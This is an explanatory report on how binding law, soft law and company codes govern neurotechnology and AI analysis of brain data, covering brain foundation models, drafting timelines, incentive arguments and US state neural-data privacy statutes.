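# Binding regulation, soft law and codes of conduct for neurotechnology and AI-based data analysis

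## Brain data, AI analysis and the kinds of rule that can govern them

Neurotechnology means devices and methods that record, analyse or alter the activity of the nervous system. Hospitals have used some of them for most of a century. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, has long been a standard test for epilepsy. Companies now sell recording devices, such as EEG headbands, directly to the public, and artificial intelligence can now draw conclusions from the recordings that a doctor reading the trace would miss.

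Legislatures, United Nations agencies, learned societies, engineering committees and companies have all written rules that affect brain devices or the data from them, though few of the rules deal with such devices specifically. They range from statutes backed by fines to statements of good intentions. *Brain‑computer interfaces and the governance system*, an OECD working paper, describes governance as fragmented and lists soft law, standardisation and corporate self-governance among the ways to shape it. Whether voluntary rules can replace binding ones is disputed, and the arguments are hard to follow without knowing what the devices record, what software can extract from the recordings and what each kind of rule consists of.

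### The devices

Implants give the clearest signal. A surgeon places electrodes in or next to the brain, and software translates the activity they pick up into cursor movements, typing or speech for people who cannot move or talk. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the implant makers Neuralink, Paradromics and Synchron as streaming data continuously from their patients. Surgery and cost have so far kept implants mostly inside medicine and research, according to *AI and Neurotechnology* (2025), a briefing from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit.

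EEG headbands and headphones need no surgery, but their signal is much worse than an implant's. The skull blurs the brain's activity, and a clenched jaw or thick hair can obscure what is left. Companies market them for sleep, meditation and concentration, on evidence that Policy Horizons Canada calls limited. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims it does. Muse sells a headband that detects dream sleep and can wake the wearer during it, and describes it as a general wellness product, not a medical device. Beacon Biosignals makes an EEG device for recording sleep at home that has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. MIT News reported in 2026 that researchers had used it in more than 40 clinical trials.

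Wristbands use electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles and so picks up the commands that nerves send to the hand. In 2024 Meta showed one that lets the wearer control augmented-reality glasses with small finger movements. These wristbands do not touch the head, and both writers and statutes differ on whether they belong in the same class as the other devices. Hanley and colleagues count recordings from the peripheral nerves as brain data, while *The Role of Soft Law in the Regulation and Governance of Neurotechnologies*, a book on international law, defines neurotechnologies by their interaction with the central nervous system.

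Stimulators instead send current or a magnetic field into nervous tissue. Implanted ones treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and some consumer headsets pass a weak current through the scalp. Some experimental implants for depression record brain activity and stimulate when the software detects a harmful pattern, so an incorrect inference leads directly to the wrong stimulation.

### From the electrode to the inference

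When someone records a session on a headset from EMOTIV, a San Francisco company, each electrode measures a voltage in the millionths of a volt. The headset amplifies this voltage, converts it to numbers more than a hundred times a second and sends them by radio to a phone or computer, where an app uploads them to the company's servers.

Under EMOTIV's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps the customer's name and email address in a user account and files the EEG recording under a separate random number. Only the account links the two. Deleting the account destroys the link but not the recording, which EMOTIV may keep for research and to improve its services. EMOTIV justifies this on the ground that EEG data on their own cannot identify anyone and are therefore not personal information. It defines "EEG data" to include what its software derives from the signal, including "performance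 metrics", so a customer's scores are treated the same way as the raw voltages.

That classification is questionable. *The Role of Soft Law in the Regulation and Governance of Neurotechnologies* finds broad consensus that neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring nervous-system activity, are personal data. EMOTIV itself lists the submission of EEG data as one of the occasions when it collects protected health information, which it defines, following US law, as individually identifiable.

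The last stage is analysis. Companies seldom publish their methods, but *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes every step for a research system named SleepFM. The system analyses recordings from polysomnography, an overnight clinic test that records brain, heart, muscle and breathing activity together. It first converts all signals to 128 measurements a second and cuts them into five-second windows. A neural network turns each window into a list of numbers that summarises its shape, and another layer relates each window to its neighbours over five minutes. A small classifier then labels each window as waking, one of three depths of sleep, or rapid-eye-movement sleep, when most dreaming occurs. Its average score is between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the group of patients, on a measure where 1 is perfect and both misses and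 false alarms lower the score. Many of its errors are in the lightest stage of sleep, where human scorers also disagree.

Software can infer attention and mood in the same way, using different labels. Developers record people who are concentrating or drifting, or who report feeling calm or upset, and train a classifier to tell the recordings apart. The classifier's output is inferred data, meaning a conclusion about a person that software has drawn from a signal. Neurable's *Privacy Policy* (2024) shows that a company can handle inferred data differently from the raw signal. Neurable, which puts EEG sensors into headphones, collects the raw signal only from customers who opt in, but computes focus scores from brain activity as a normal part of the product. These labels have a weaker basis than sleep stages, because sleep scorers have an agreed manual and there is none for focus. Institutions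 have acted on such readings anyway. Policy Horizons Canada cites Chinese factories and military units that in 2018 had workers wear sensor-fitted hats to monitor fatigue and sudden changes of emotion.

### Why old recordings matter more than they did

Until recently, developers who wanted software to detect seizures needed recordings in which a neurologist had marked the seizures by hand, and the finished program could do nothing else. A brain foundation model is a large AI model trained on many people's brain recordings and then adapted to many tasks. Hanley and colleagues explain that developers hide a short stretch of a recording, have the model predict it from what comes before and after, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. This training doesn't require labels, so developers can use almost any archive of recordings. A conventional epilepsy detector might train on 80 hours of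 EEG, while a foundation model named BrainWave trained on more than 40,000. Adapting the trained model to a new task then takes very little labelled data. BrainWave needed five labelled examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease.

This gives value to recordings that were no longer needed for their original purpose. Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia collected EEG from over 14,000 patients, and Hanley and colleagues date the collection to the early 2000s. Developers have since used these recordings to train several of the leading brain models. Headband makers also hold archives, and one of them, Muse, has built a brain model from its users' sessions.

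The AI model SleepFM is the best evidence that old recordings can yield new information. Its largest source of data is a Stanford clinic's collection, which begins in 1999. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* (2026) notes that clinics often reduce a night of polysomnography to one index of interrupted breathing. Thapa and colleagues instead matched the Stanford recordings with the patients' later medical records and tested whether one night's recording could predict illnesses first diagnosed more than a week later. They evaluated the model on 1,041 disease categories, using 5,019 patients whose data they had held back from training. For 130 of these categories, when the model compared two patients, it gave the higher risk to the one who fell ill sooner at least 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 89% for Parkinson's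 disease and 85% for dementia.

Age explains some of that. A simpler model that knew only age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity reached 79% for death from any cause, against SleepFM's 84%. The recordings added more for neurological conditions, where a related score rose from 0.62 to 0.70 even when SleepFM had no demographic data. The patients had gone to a sleep clinic for a reason, so they do not represent the general public. A night of polysomnography also records far more than a headband does, so the results do not show that a meditation app could predict Parkinson's. Still, Thapa and colleagues needed linked medical records only to train and test the system. Running the trained model on someone else's recording requires no diagnosis, though adapting it to a new group of patients did require some retraining.

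Rules that apply only when data are collected, such as consent requirements, miss inferences that become possible later. A patient in 1999 could not have agreed to or refused an inference that nobody knew how to make. Rules on how long a company may keep a recording, or what it may infer from it, are more likely to cover such inferences. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, goes further in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026). It argues that policy should address the whole chain of devices, data pipelines, models and cloud services, because protecting individuals' data will not be enough.

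### Names for the instruments

*Hard law* means legally binding rules that a court or public authority can enforce. It includes constitutions and statutes, such as the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), which added neural data to the sensitive data that the state's privacy act protects.

*Soft law* means rules that state expectations but are not themselves legally enforceable. It includes recommendations from international bodies, such as UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, and voluntary charters, such as the European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025). It also includes three narrower kinds of text. A *professional code* is a set of rules of conduct that a profession or learned society makes for its members, whom it can usually expel but rarely sanction in other ways. A *voluntary standard* is a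 written technical or reporting specification that nobody is legally required to follow, such as a file format for EEG. A *company pledge* is a public promise by one or more companies about their own conduct. For example, Neurable offers customers access to their data and deletion of it, explaining that it is still too small for the general state privacy laws to apply and does this ["as a courtesy to you"](#).

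A *mixed instrument* is a non-binding text that has been given legal consequences by a law, a contract or a regulator. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment, for example, bind nobody on their own, but a borrower who signs a loan agreement containing them must comply. Any of the softer texts can gain legal consequences this way, even if its wording stays the same.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

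*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a much-used paper in international relations, replaces the crude labels "hard" and "soft" with three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts and agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. Each can vary independently. The paper also uses "soft" more broadly than the sense given above. It counts a binding treaty as soft if the treaty is full of vague aspirations and no court has authority to apply it, whereas in the narrower sense such a treaty is still law.

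They devised the scales for agreements between states, but the scales work tolerably well for brain data.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's privacy act, as amended in 2024 | High: binds the companies in its scope | Medium to high: defined categories of data, beside open duties such as reasonable security | High: the attorney general and district attorneys enforce it in court |
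| UNESCO's 2025 recommendation | Low: addresses states without binding them | Low to medium: mainly principles | Low: states report to UNESCO, which cannot penalise them |
| A technical standard for EEG files | Low: anyone may ignore it | High: exact fields and units | Low: no authority polices its use |
| EMOTIV's privacy policy | Low to medium: users accept it as a term of service, but the company can rewrite it at any time | Medium: a detailed filing system for recordings, beside "commercially reasonable" security | Low: mainly the company's own internal audits |

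The grades are rough, and the last row is the most arguable, because a regulator may treat a broken privacy promise as deception.

A rule does not have to be exact to be binding. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. The amendment sets no retention period and does not define a brain recording, but it is legally binding, and the country's Supreme Court relied on it in a 2023 case against EMOTIV. By contrast, an EEG file format may specify the unit of voltage and the order of every field precisely enough to settle whether a file conforms, yet companies can legally use a different format.

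Whether a rule's vagueness matters depends largely on whether the power to interpret it is delegated to a court or agency. The Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the meaning to judges, whose decisions have built up a detailed body of law. Abbott and colleagues rank that combination of loose wording and strong courts almost level with full legalization. Without a court or agency, whoever has to obey a vague rule usually interprets it. EMOTIV, for example, decides in the first instance what security is commercially reasonable for itself. A precise rule is also not necessarily a strict one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but ignore a limit of 55.

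### Uptake, compliance and effect

None of the three scales measures whether a rule works. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could ask whether more legalized rules are better obeyed. Assessing whether a rule works requires three separate measures. Uptake is the share of those addressed by an instrument who adopt or sign it. Compliance is the share of adopters, or of those bound by the instrument, who do what it requires. Effect is how much the instrument changes conduct compared with what would have happened without it.

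A hypothetical case shows how much uptake, compliance and effect can differ. Suppose an industry has 100 headband makers, and a trade association drafts a pledge to delete a customer's recordings within 30 days of a request. Ninety firms sign. An auditor later finds that 81 of them delete on time, and that none of the ten other firms do. Uptake is 90%, and compliance among the signatories is also 90% (81 of 90). But suppose too that a large retailer had been demanding prompt deletion for years, and that the same 81 firms would have kept doing it without the pledge. The pledge then has no effect, because 81% of the industry would delete on time either way.

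Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 firms sign a stricter pledge and only 12 keep it, including two that would have behaved that way anyway. Uptake is 20% and compliance 60%, both far worse. The pledge changes the behaviour of ten firms, or ten percentage points of the industry, provided it doesn't affect how the other 80 behave.

A statute binds every firm in scope, so its effect doesn't depend on voluntary uptake. Measuring that effect still requires subtracting what firms would have done anyway. A law against something that no company does would therefore change nothing, even with perfect compliance.

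Signatures are easy to count, while checking compliance takes an audit. A rule's effect is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe how the same industry would have behaved without it. Researchers have to estimate this from firms that did not sign, from the years before the rule, or from places that lack it. Comparing signers with non-signers can easily mislead, because firms that already behave well have the least to lose by signing.

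## The argument that law is too slow and the argument that soft law is too weak

The effect of a rule is hard to measure, so much of the dispute over binding and voluntary rules relies on general reasoning about how legislatures and companies behave. Supporters of soft law argue that legislation comes too late to govern a technology that changes every year, while supporters of binding rules argue that companies will drop any voluntary norm that costs them money. Both arguments depend on factual claims, and evidence already exists for some of them.

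### The case for starting with soft law

The argument for soft law has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology changes faster than legislatures can make or amend law.
2. Early rules rest on ignorance of what a technology will do, and late rules meet products that people already depend on.
3. Soft law is faster to make and easier to revise than legislation.
4. So soft law should come first.

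Legal scholars call the claim that technology changes faster than law the *pacing problem*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has made this argument for more than a decade, and his *Addressing the Pacing Problem* (2011) includes neuroscience among the technologies developing faster than their oversight. An extreme example is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US law that banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Scientists later found that about half of the chemicals they tested cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the clause. Congress did not relax it until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues.

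The best answer to the pacing problem is that a well-drafted statute seldom needs changing. A technology-neutral statute regulates conduct, such as selling sensitive information without consent, whatever device the information came from. The Delaney Clause became outdated because Congress had written a scientific assumption into it. A general duty to sell safe food would have still worked after toxicology changed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, argues that lawmakers who rush to govern something new may sacrifice law's durability and generality.

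Someone still has to decide whether general wording covers a new case. EMOTIV's view that EEG recordings are not personal information can stand in most places until a regulator or court rejects it, which may take years. Several US states chose not to wait. Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, describes their statutes as a shift away from the broad, technology-neutral privacy laws of the previous decade. Yet *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), a briefing note on the Vermont legislature's website, explains that the states have mostly needed only to define neural data and extend to it the protection that an existing privacy act gave to other sensitive data. Technology-neutral laws therefore still need some revision, but occasionally adding a definition is a much smaller job than one would expect from the pacing problem.

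A gap between technology and law also does no harm if no problems arise in the meantime. The Technology Liberation Front blog post *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) points out that only some of the problems a new technology makes possible ever occur. That is a reason not to rush rules of any kind, so it doesn't help in choosing between a statute and a code.

The claim about early and late rules comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he argued in 1980 that society can easily redirect a technology in its early years but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Carmakers could have changed their designs cheaply in 1908, when nobody could foresee smog. A headband maker with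 a few hundred customers can likewise cheaply change how it stores recordings. Once it has trained its products on all the recordings it has collected, the same change may require retraining or withdrawing the software.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental and safety regulation, argues that experience refutes the extreme version of this dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, as when a redesigned engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before acting, but the controls eventually caught up. The article adds that this counts as success only if the damage is reversible. It also finds that regulators do worse when the cause of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when nobody can define what the technology will be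 able to do.

Some harms involving brain data are easier to legislate against than others. Leaking or selling recordings is a familiar kind of harm, and legislators can forbid it without understanding neuroscience. It is harder to write a rule about an inference that nobody yet knows how to draw. Waiting until the inference is possible may not work either, because developers cannot easily remove one person's recording from a model already trained on it.

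Even where Collingridge's dilemma applies, it gives little support to soft law. A committee drafting a voluntary code in a technology's first years knows as little as a legislature. If the rules come late, a company that depends on its archive will find a code easier to disregard than a statute. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which meant keeping several options open and avoiding large sunk costs. Legislators can follow that advice by temporarily banning the sharing of recordings, since a ban is easy to lift and a shared recording is hard to get back. The advice is less clear for storage limits, because deletion is irreversible too. A strict limit in the early 2000s would have destroyed archives that developers have since used to train seizure and sleep models.

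### Comparing the drafting times

The claim that soft law is faster is the easiest to test, because the dates are on record. Marchant defends it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021), describing soft law as flexible, easy to experiment with and not limited by national borders. He recalls that some participants in discussions of nanotechnology 15 years earlier insisted that only hard law would be adequate, but the United States still had no statute specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

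In neurotechnology, however, soft law has taken years to produce. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, spent five years, from 2015 to 2019, on workshops and consultations before it adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019). It wrote in the preamble that fast-moving neurotechnologies "might require agile forms of governance". UNESCO's own recommendation came into force in November 2025 after six years of work, according to Smedley (2025), writing for the UK's national commission for UNESCO.

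According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, members introduced the state's neural data bill on 10 January 2024, the governor signed it 98 days later, on 17 April, and it took effect in August. Yonah's *The First Meeting of the Unesco Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2024) records that 24 experts met in Paris five days after the signing to start on UNESCO's first draft. Montana and Connecticut had followed Colorado and California by June 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*, so four US states had binding rules before UNESCO's members voted on its non-binding text.

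The comparison favors Colorado, however, because the OECD and UNESCO totals include years of study, while the 98 days begin with a finished bill. KFF Health News reported that Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist and medical director of the advocacy group the Neurorights Foundation, began worrying about consumer brain devices around 2021 and proposed a law to a state legislator around 2023. UNESCO took two years from the formal mandate its General Conference gave in November 2023, which is still more than seven times as long as Colorado's 98 days. But UNESCO has 194 member states, while the Colorado bill needed only the approval of the governor and two chambers, which passed it by 61 votes to 1 and 34 to 0.

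The texts also differ in scope. Colorado added a definition to its 2021 privacy act, while the OECD wrote nine principles on subjects from safety testing to public debate. A broader statute can take years to pass, as it did in Vermont. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, the governor vetoed a comprehensive privacy bill in 2024, and the legislature failed to override him. A different version, which lists neural data as sensitive, became law in June 2026 and takes effect in 2028.

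| Text | Preparation began | Formal procedure | Who had to agree | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | 2015 | Adopted December 2019 | OECD member governments | Nine principles |
| UNESCO recommendation | 2019 | November 2023 to November 2025 | UNESCO member states | Global ethical framework |
| Colorado neural data statute | About 2023 | January to April 2024 | One state | New definitions in an existing act |
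| Vermont privacy act | By 2024 | First bill vetoed in 2024, new one signed June 2026 | One state | Comprehensive privacy law |

In these four cases, breadth and the number of parties seem to explain drafting time better than legal force does, though so small a sample cannot settle much. Soft law may well be faster when one company or a small group writes it, since a company acting alone can rewrite its privacy policy in an afternoon. The dates provide no evidence that international recommendations are faster to draft than binding law.

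Legislatures that act quickly can pass bad laws. In May 2024, a month after signing the neural data bill, Colorado's governor signed a much broader AI act "with reservations". Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), a law firm's analysis, recounts his warning that the act needed refinement before it took effect. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that Colorado replaced it with a far narrower act in May 2026, less than two months before it was due to take effect. This case supports Marchant's complaint that legislatures often act before anyone understands the subject, but it also shows that legislators can correct a mistake before anyone has to comply with it.

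The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before the voluntary technical standards meant to support it were ready. Developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk were to rely on these standards to learn how to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, cites the standards' "delayed preparation" as one reason the burden on companies was unexpectedly heavy. Legislators postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into products will now apply from August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026, four of the draft standards were still out for public consultation, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

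EU legislators passed that amendment less than eight months after the European Commission proposed it. The OECD, by contrast, gave itself up to five years to report on how governments were implementing its recommendation, and up to ten years between later reports. It could revise the text sooner, but even a non-binding text is not easy to revise if dozens of governments must agree to the new wording.

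### The case for binding rules

The argument against relying on soft law is shorter:

1. A company gains by departing from a norm that is costly to follow.
2. Soft law puts no price on departure.
3. So companies will depart from it.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, so the dispute is over how many norms are costly. Some benefit the companies that follow them. A company that uses a common file format can exchange recordings with hospitals and researchers, so it needs no threat to keep using it. Marchant accepts in his Carnegie Council essay that guidelines work better when every company has its own reason to follow them. He adds that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits, such as those that require giving up ways to manipulate people. Many rules on brain data are of this harder kind. For example, a promise to delete recordings has become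 more expensive to keep now that developers can train foundation models on old archives.

Breaking a soft-law commitment can have consequences even if no court imposes them, so the premise that it has none is false as it stands. Customers, for example, may leave a company that breaks its word. But they can punish only the breaches they find out about, and a headband's owner cannot see whether the company has deleted a file from its server. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised, which leaves customers with little evidence to judge by.

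Some investors will press a company to follow good practice, because a later privacy law could make a carelessly collected data archive worthless. Others will want the company to keep everything, because they value the archive as training material.

Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores accepted guidelines, and Marchant considers this a powerful incentive to follow them. But liability insurance is worth buying only if courts may award damages, so the incentive depends on binding law. Marchant also notes that courts sometimes hold companies liable for ignoring principles that have become well established in their industry, so here too soft law relies on binding law for enforcement.

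Professional norms work best when the profession controls something its members need. Leading journals refuse papers on stem cells unless the researchers show they followed agreed standards, and Marchant credits this with making the standards effective. The same requirement would influence a university laboratory that records EEG, but would have little effect on a company that sells headbands and never submits papers.

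The threat of legislation is probably the most important of these incentives, and Marchant relies on it in the case of self-driving cars. More than a dozen governments have issued guidelines for these cars, and he expects companies to have reason to comply because formal regulation could cost them more. But the threat applies to a whole industry, while each company decides for itself whether to comply. Suppose that 100 headband makers sign a pledge that costs each of them $200,000 to keep, and that a statute would cost each of them $2 million. The chance of a statute is 10% if they all keep the pledge and 60% if they all break it. Breaking it together would add 50 percentage points to the risk, an expected cost of $1 million each, so the industry does better to keep the pledge. But if each company contributes equally to the risk, one company that breaks the pledge alone adds only half a percentage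 point. It saves $200,000 at an expected cost to itself of $10,000. Every company has the same incentive, so the pledge may collapse even though all of them would be better off keeping it.

An industry can escape this trap if a trade association can expose or expel defectors, or if one company is so large that its conduct decides whether legislators act. The threat of legislation must also be believable. Near-unanimous votes in Colorado, California and Montana make it believable for neural data in the American states. For AI more generally, the threat nearly disappeared in 2025, when a federal budget bill included a ten-year halt on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the provision before passing the bill.

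Some evidence supports the conclusion that companies will depart from voluntary norms. KFF Health News reports that the Neurorights Foundation examined 30 companies that sell neurotechnology online and found that 29 have access to customers' brain data and set no meaningful limits on that access. Nearly all of them can share the data with third parties. The Foundation campaigns for legislation, so its judgment of which limits are "meaningful" calls for some caution. More importantly, the figure does not show how many of the companies had accepted a voluntary norm, so they may have broken their promises or never made any.

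### Whether soft law delays legislation or prepares it

Some critics go further and argue that soft law does damage. They use the term *ethics washing* for adopting ethical principles to look responsible and keep binding rules away. A company that has published principles can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem, and legislators with many other bills to consider may accept this. If they do, the pledge prevents a statute even if it changes nothing inside the company.

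To prove the charge, a critic would have to show that the voluntary text dissuaded legislators who would otherwise have acted. This is hard to show, as nanotechnology illustrates. Marchant cites the 15 years without a dedicated American statute as proof that legislation is slow, but the same gap is also consistent with ethics washing, in which guidelines remove the pressure to legislate.

Legislatures can also pass laws that state principles but impose few specific duties. In 2026 Vermont recognised an individual right to "mental and neural data privacy", but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the statute does not define "neurotechnology" or place specific duties on businesses. Vermonters get usable protection from the separate privacy act instead.

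Defenders of soft law reply that it often prepares legislation by giving governments agreed terms and a starting text. UN News (2025) describes UNESCO's recommendation as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. Smedley reports that UNESCO is helping more than 80 countries turn its principles into national law. She wrote six days after the neurotechnology recommendation came into force, so that number must mostly reflect UNESCO's earlier work on the ethics of AI. It also includes all countries receiving help, some of which may never pass a law.

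Legislation in the American states gives little support to either side. The states legislated while UNESCO was still drafting its recommendation, so the prospect of an international text evidently did not delay them. There is also little sign that the OECD's text contributed to Colorado's bill, which Pauzauskie traces to his conversation with a legislator in his home town.

### What evidence could decide

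Most of the premises are empirical, although researchers would need different data for each.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Technology changes faster than law | How often new devices have forced legislatures to amend general privacy statutes, and what harm people suffered in the meantime |
| Early rules rest on ignorance | Whether rules written before mass sales misjudged the harms that later appeared |
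| Late rules meet entrenched products | What it cost companies to comply with rules that arrived after mass sales |
| Soft law is faster to make and revise | Drafting and revision times for binding and non-binding texts of similar breadth, with similar numbers of parties |
| Important norms are costly to follow | Companies' compliance costs, and what they earn from recordings they would otherwise delete |
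| Soft law puts no price on departure | Changes in sales, investment and insurance terms after a company is caught breaking a voluntary norm |
| Companies depart from soft law | Independent audits of companies that signed a norm and of similar companies that did not |
| Soft law delays legislation, or prepares it | Lobbying records, the drafting history of bills, and the dates of statutes in similar places with and without a voluntary scheme |

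The conclusion that soft law should come first rests partly on a value judgment. Even if soft law were always faster, someone would have to judge whether it is worse to restrict a harmless product for a few years or to leave a harmful one unrestricted. A patient waiting for a speech implant and an employee whose manager wants to monitor her attention could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about which is worse.

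## What binding law covers

A company that sells a brain device has to check three kinds of binding law. Privacy statutes apply because of the type of data it collects, medical-device rules because of the purpose it sells the product for, and AI rules because of what its software does with the recording. Each has gaps that the others only partly fill. Three products show where these gaps are: an EEG headband that gives its wearer a focus score, a muscle-signal wristband for controlling a computer, and software that infers a person's mood by following their eyes through a camera, without measuring the nervous system.

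### Neural data in American state law

At least six US states have enacted privacy statutes that cover neural data. The statutes in Colorado, California and Montana are in force. Connecticut's took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's note *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections* (2026). Delaware's takes effect in January 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028.

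The definitions all start from information generated by measuring the activity of the nervous system, but then diverge. Victory (2025) compares the first four in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* and finds that they differ in which parts of the nervous system they cover, how they treat inferences, and whether they apply only when a company uses the data to identify someone.

California, Colorado and Montana cover both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body). Connecticut covers only the central system. So does Vermont, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), another law firm's analysis. The headband measures the brain, so its recordings meet this part of every definition. The wristband probably qualifies in California, because the muscle signal closely follows the firing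 of the peripheral nerve, and probably doesn't in Connecticut or Vermont. That exclusion is arguable, because the nerve cells that drive the forearm muscles have their cell bodies in the spinal cord. Victory doubts that anyone can fully separate the two systems' data.

The mood software falls outside the definitions in all five states. California excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Montana excludes the physical effects of nerve activity and gives pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples. Connecticut and Vermont have no such exclusion, but a camera pointed at someone's eyes doesn't measure the brain or spinal cord. Montana's exclusion may also apply to the wristband, because a muscle's electrical activity is arguably motor activity.

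A focus score is a harder case because the headband's software infers it from a brain signal, and neither California's nor Connecticut's definition expressly mentions such scores. California excludes only what comes from nonneural information, which suggests that inferences from neural information are covered, and Connecticut's definition begins with "any information". Many products also combine data from several sources. If a headband also measures pulse and breathing, and its software combines these with the brain signal into one stress score, California's wording doesn't settle whether that score is neural data.

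Colorado's definition is the most puzzling. The statute treats "biological data" as sensitive and defines them as measurements of the body or nervous system that a company uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". The definition includes neural data. Victory reads the identification condition as applying to neural data too. On that reading, the statute would cover few consumer products, if any, because companies don't currently use brain recordings to identify people.

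The added sentence can also be read to cover all neural data, whatever the company does with them. The Colorado General Assembly's opening declaration supports this reading. It lists biological data and neural data as separate additions to the privacy act, attaches the identification condition only to biological data, and includes a finding that neural data always contain information that may link them to an identifiable person. A declaration can guide a court, but it doesn't replace the operative text, so a headband maker in Colorado cannot be sure that the 2024 amendment applies to it. Alabama's HB 263, one of the nine bills that Cooley (2026) surveyed early that year, avoids this drafting problem by defining the two kinds of data separately and regulating both.

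### Which companies the state laws bind

Montana's legislators added "neurotechnology data" to the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act but left the definition of a covered "entity" unchanged. The act still covers only organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data, so a headband maker that never handles genetic data may have no duties under it. Victory suspects that legislators carried the old definition over by accident.

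Whether these laws apply also depends on the size of the business. Suppose a headband maker has 8,000 customers in each of the six states, annual revenue of $4 million, no income from selling data and no genetic data. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) sets out the thresholds for the first four states. California's act applies to businesses with revenue above $25 million, to those that buy, sell or share the data of 100,000 residents or households, and to those that earn half their revenue from selling personal information. Colorado's applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 people a year, or 25,000 if they profit from selling data. The headband maker is too small for either act to apply. It is also below Delaware's threshold of 10,000 consumers (Delaware News, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware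 Residents and Businesses*, 2026).

Connecticut's act does bind the company, because it applies to any business that controls sensitive data. Vermont's will bind it from 2028, because its threshold for sensitive data is 3,000 consumers. All six statutes cover neural data, but only these two would bind the company. Neurotechnology start-ups often have few customers, so they can fall below the older thresholds.

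### What the state laws require

A company covered by these laws has different duties in each state. In California, customers can tell the company to limit its use of their neural data to what the service needs, but it doesn't have to ask their permission first. This right applies only when the company uses the data to infer characteristics about a person. Calculating a focus score meets that condition, but storing a raw recording may not.

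Colorado requires companies to get consent before processing the data. Under the state's privacy rules, a company must delete the data, or make them permanently anonymous or inaccessible, within a reasonable time after a customer withdraws consent. It must also ask for consent again if the customer hasn't interacted with it for 24 months, which constrains archives of old recordings. Montana requires separate express consent before a company passes the data to most third parties, and forbids storing them in countries that the US government has sanctioned or named as foreign adversaries.

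Vermont's statute sets the strictest limits on what developers can later do with a recording. The company needs consent, and each use must also be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose for which the recording was collected. As Cooley reads it, a company that collects EEG for a focus app could not license the recordings to pharmaceutical researchers or use them to train third parties' AI models, even if the customer had agreed to the collection. Cooley considers it an open question whether the company could train its own model to improve the same app. A company might try to avoid the limit by listing AI training as a purpose from the start.

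Vermont's limits do not apply to recordings that meet the statute's standard for de-identification. The reach of the limits therefore depends heavily on whether an EEG recording without a name can still identify someone. EMOTIV says it cannot, but Colorado's legislators said it can. Vermont's statute also exempts health information already protected by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, so a recording made in a hospital can come under different rules from the same recording made at home.

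Classifying data as sensitive doesn't usually prevent its sale. Connecticut allows a company to sell neural data if the consumer consents, although in May 2026 it banned the sale of precise location data altogether, according to WilmerHale. Delaware is stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that a company there will be able to sell sensitive data only if the consumer consents and the disclosure is strictly necessary for something the consumer asked for.

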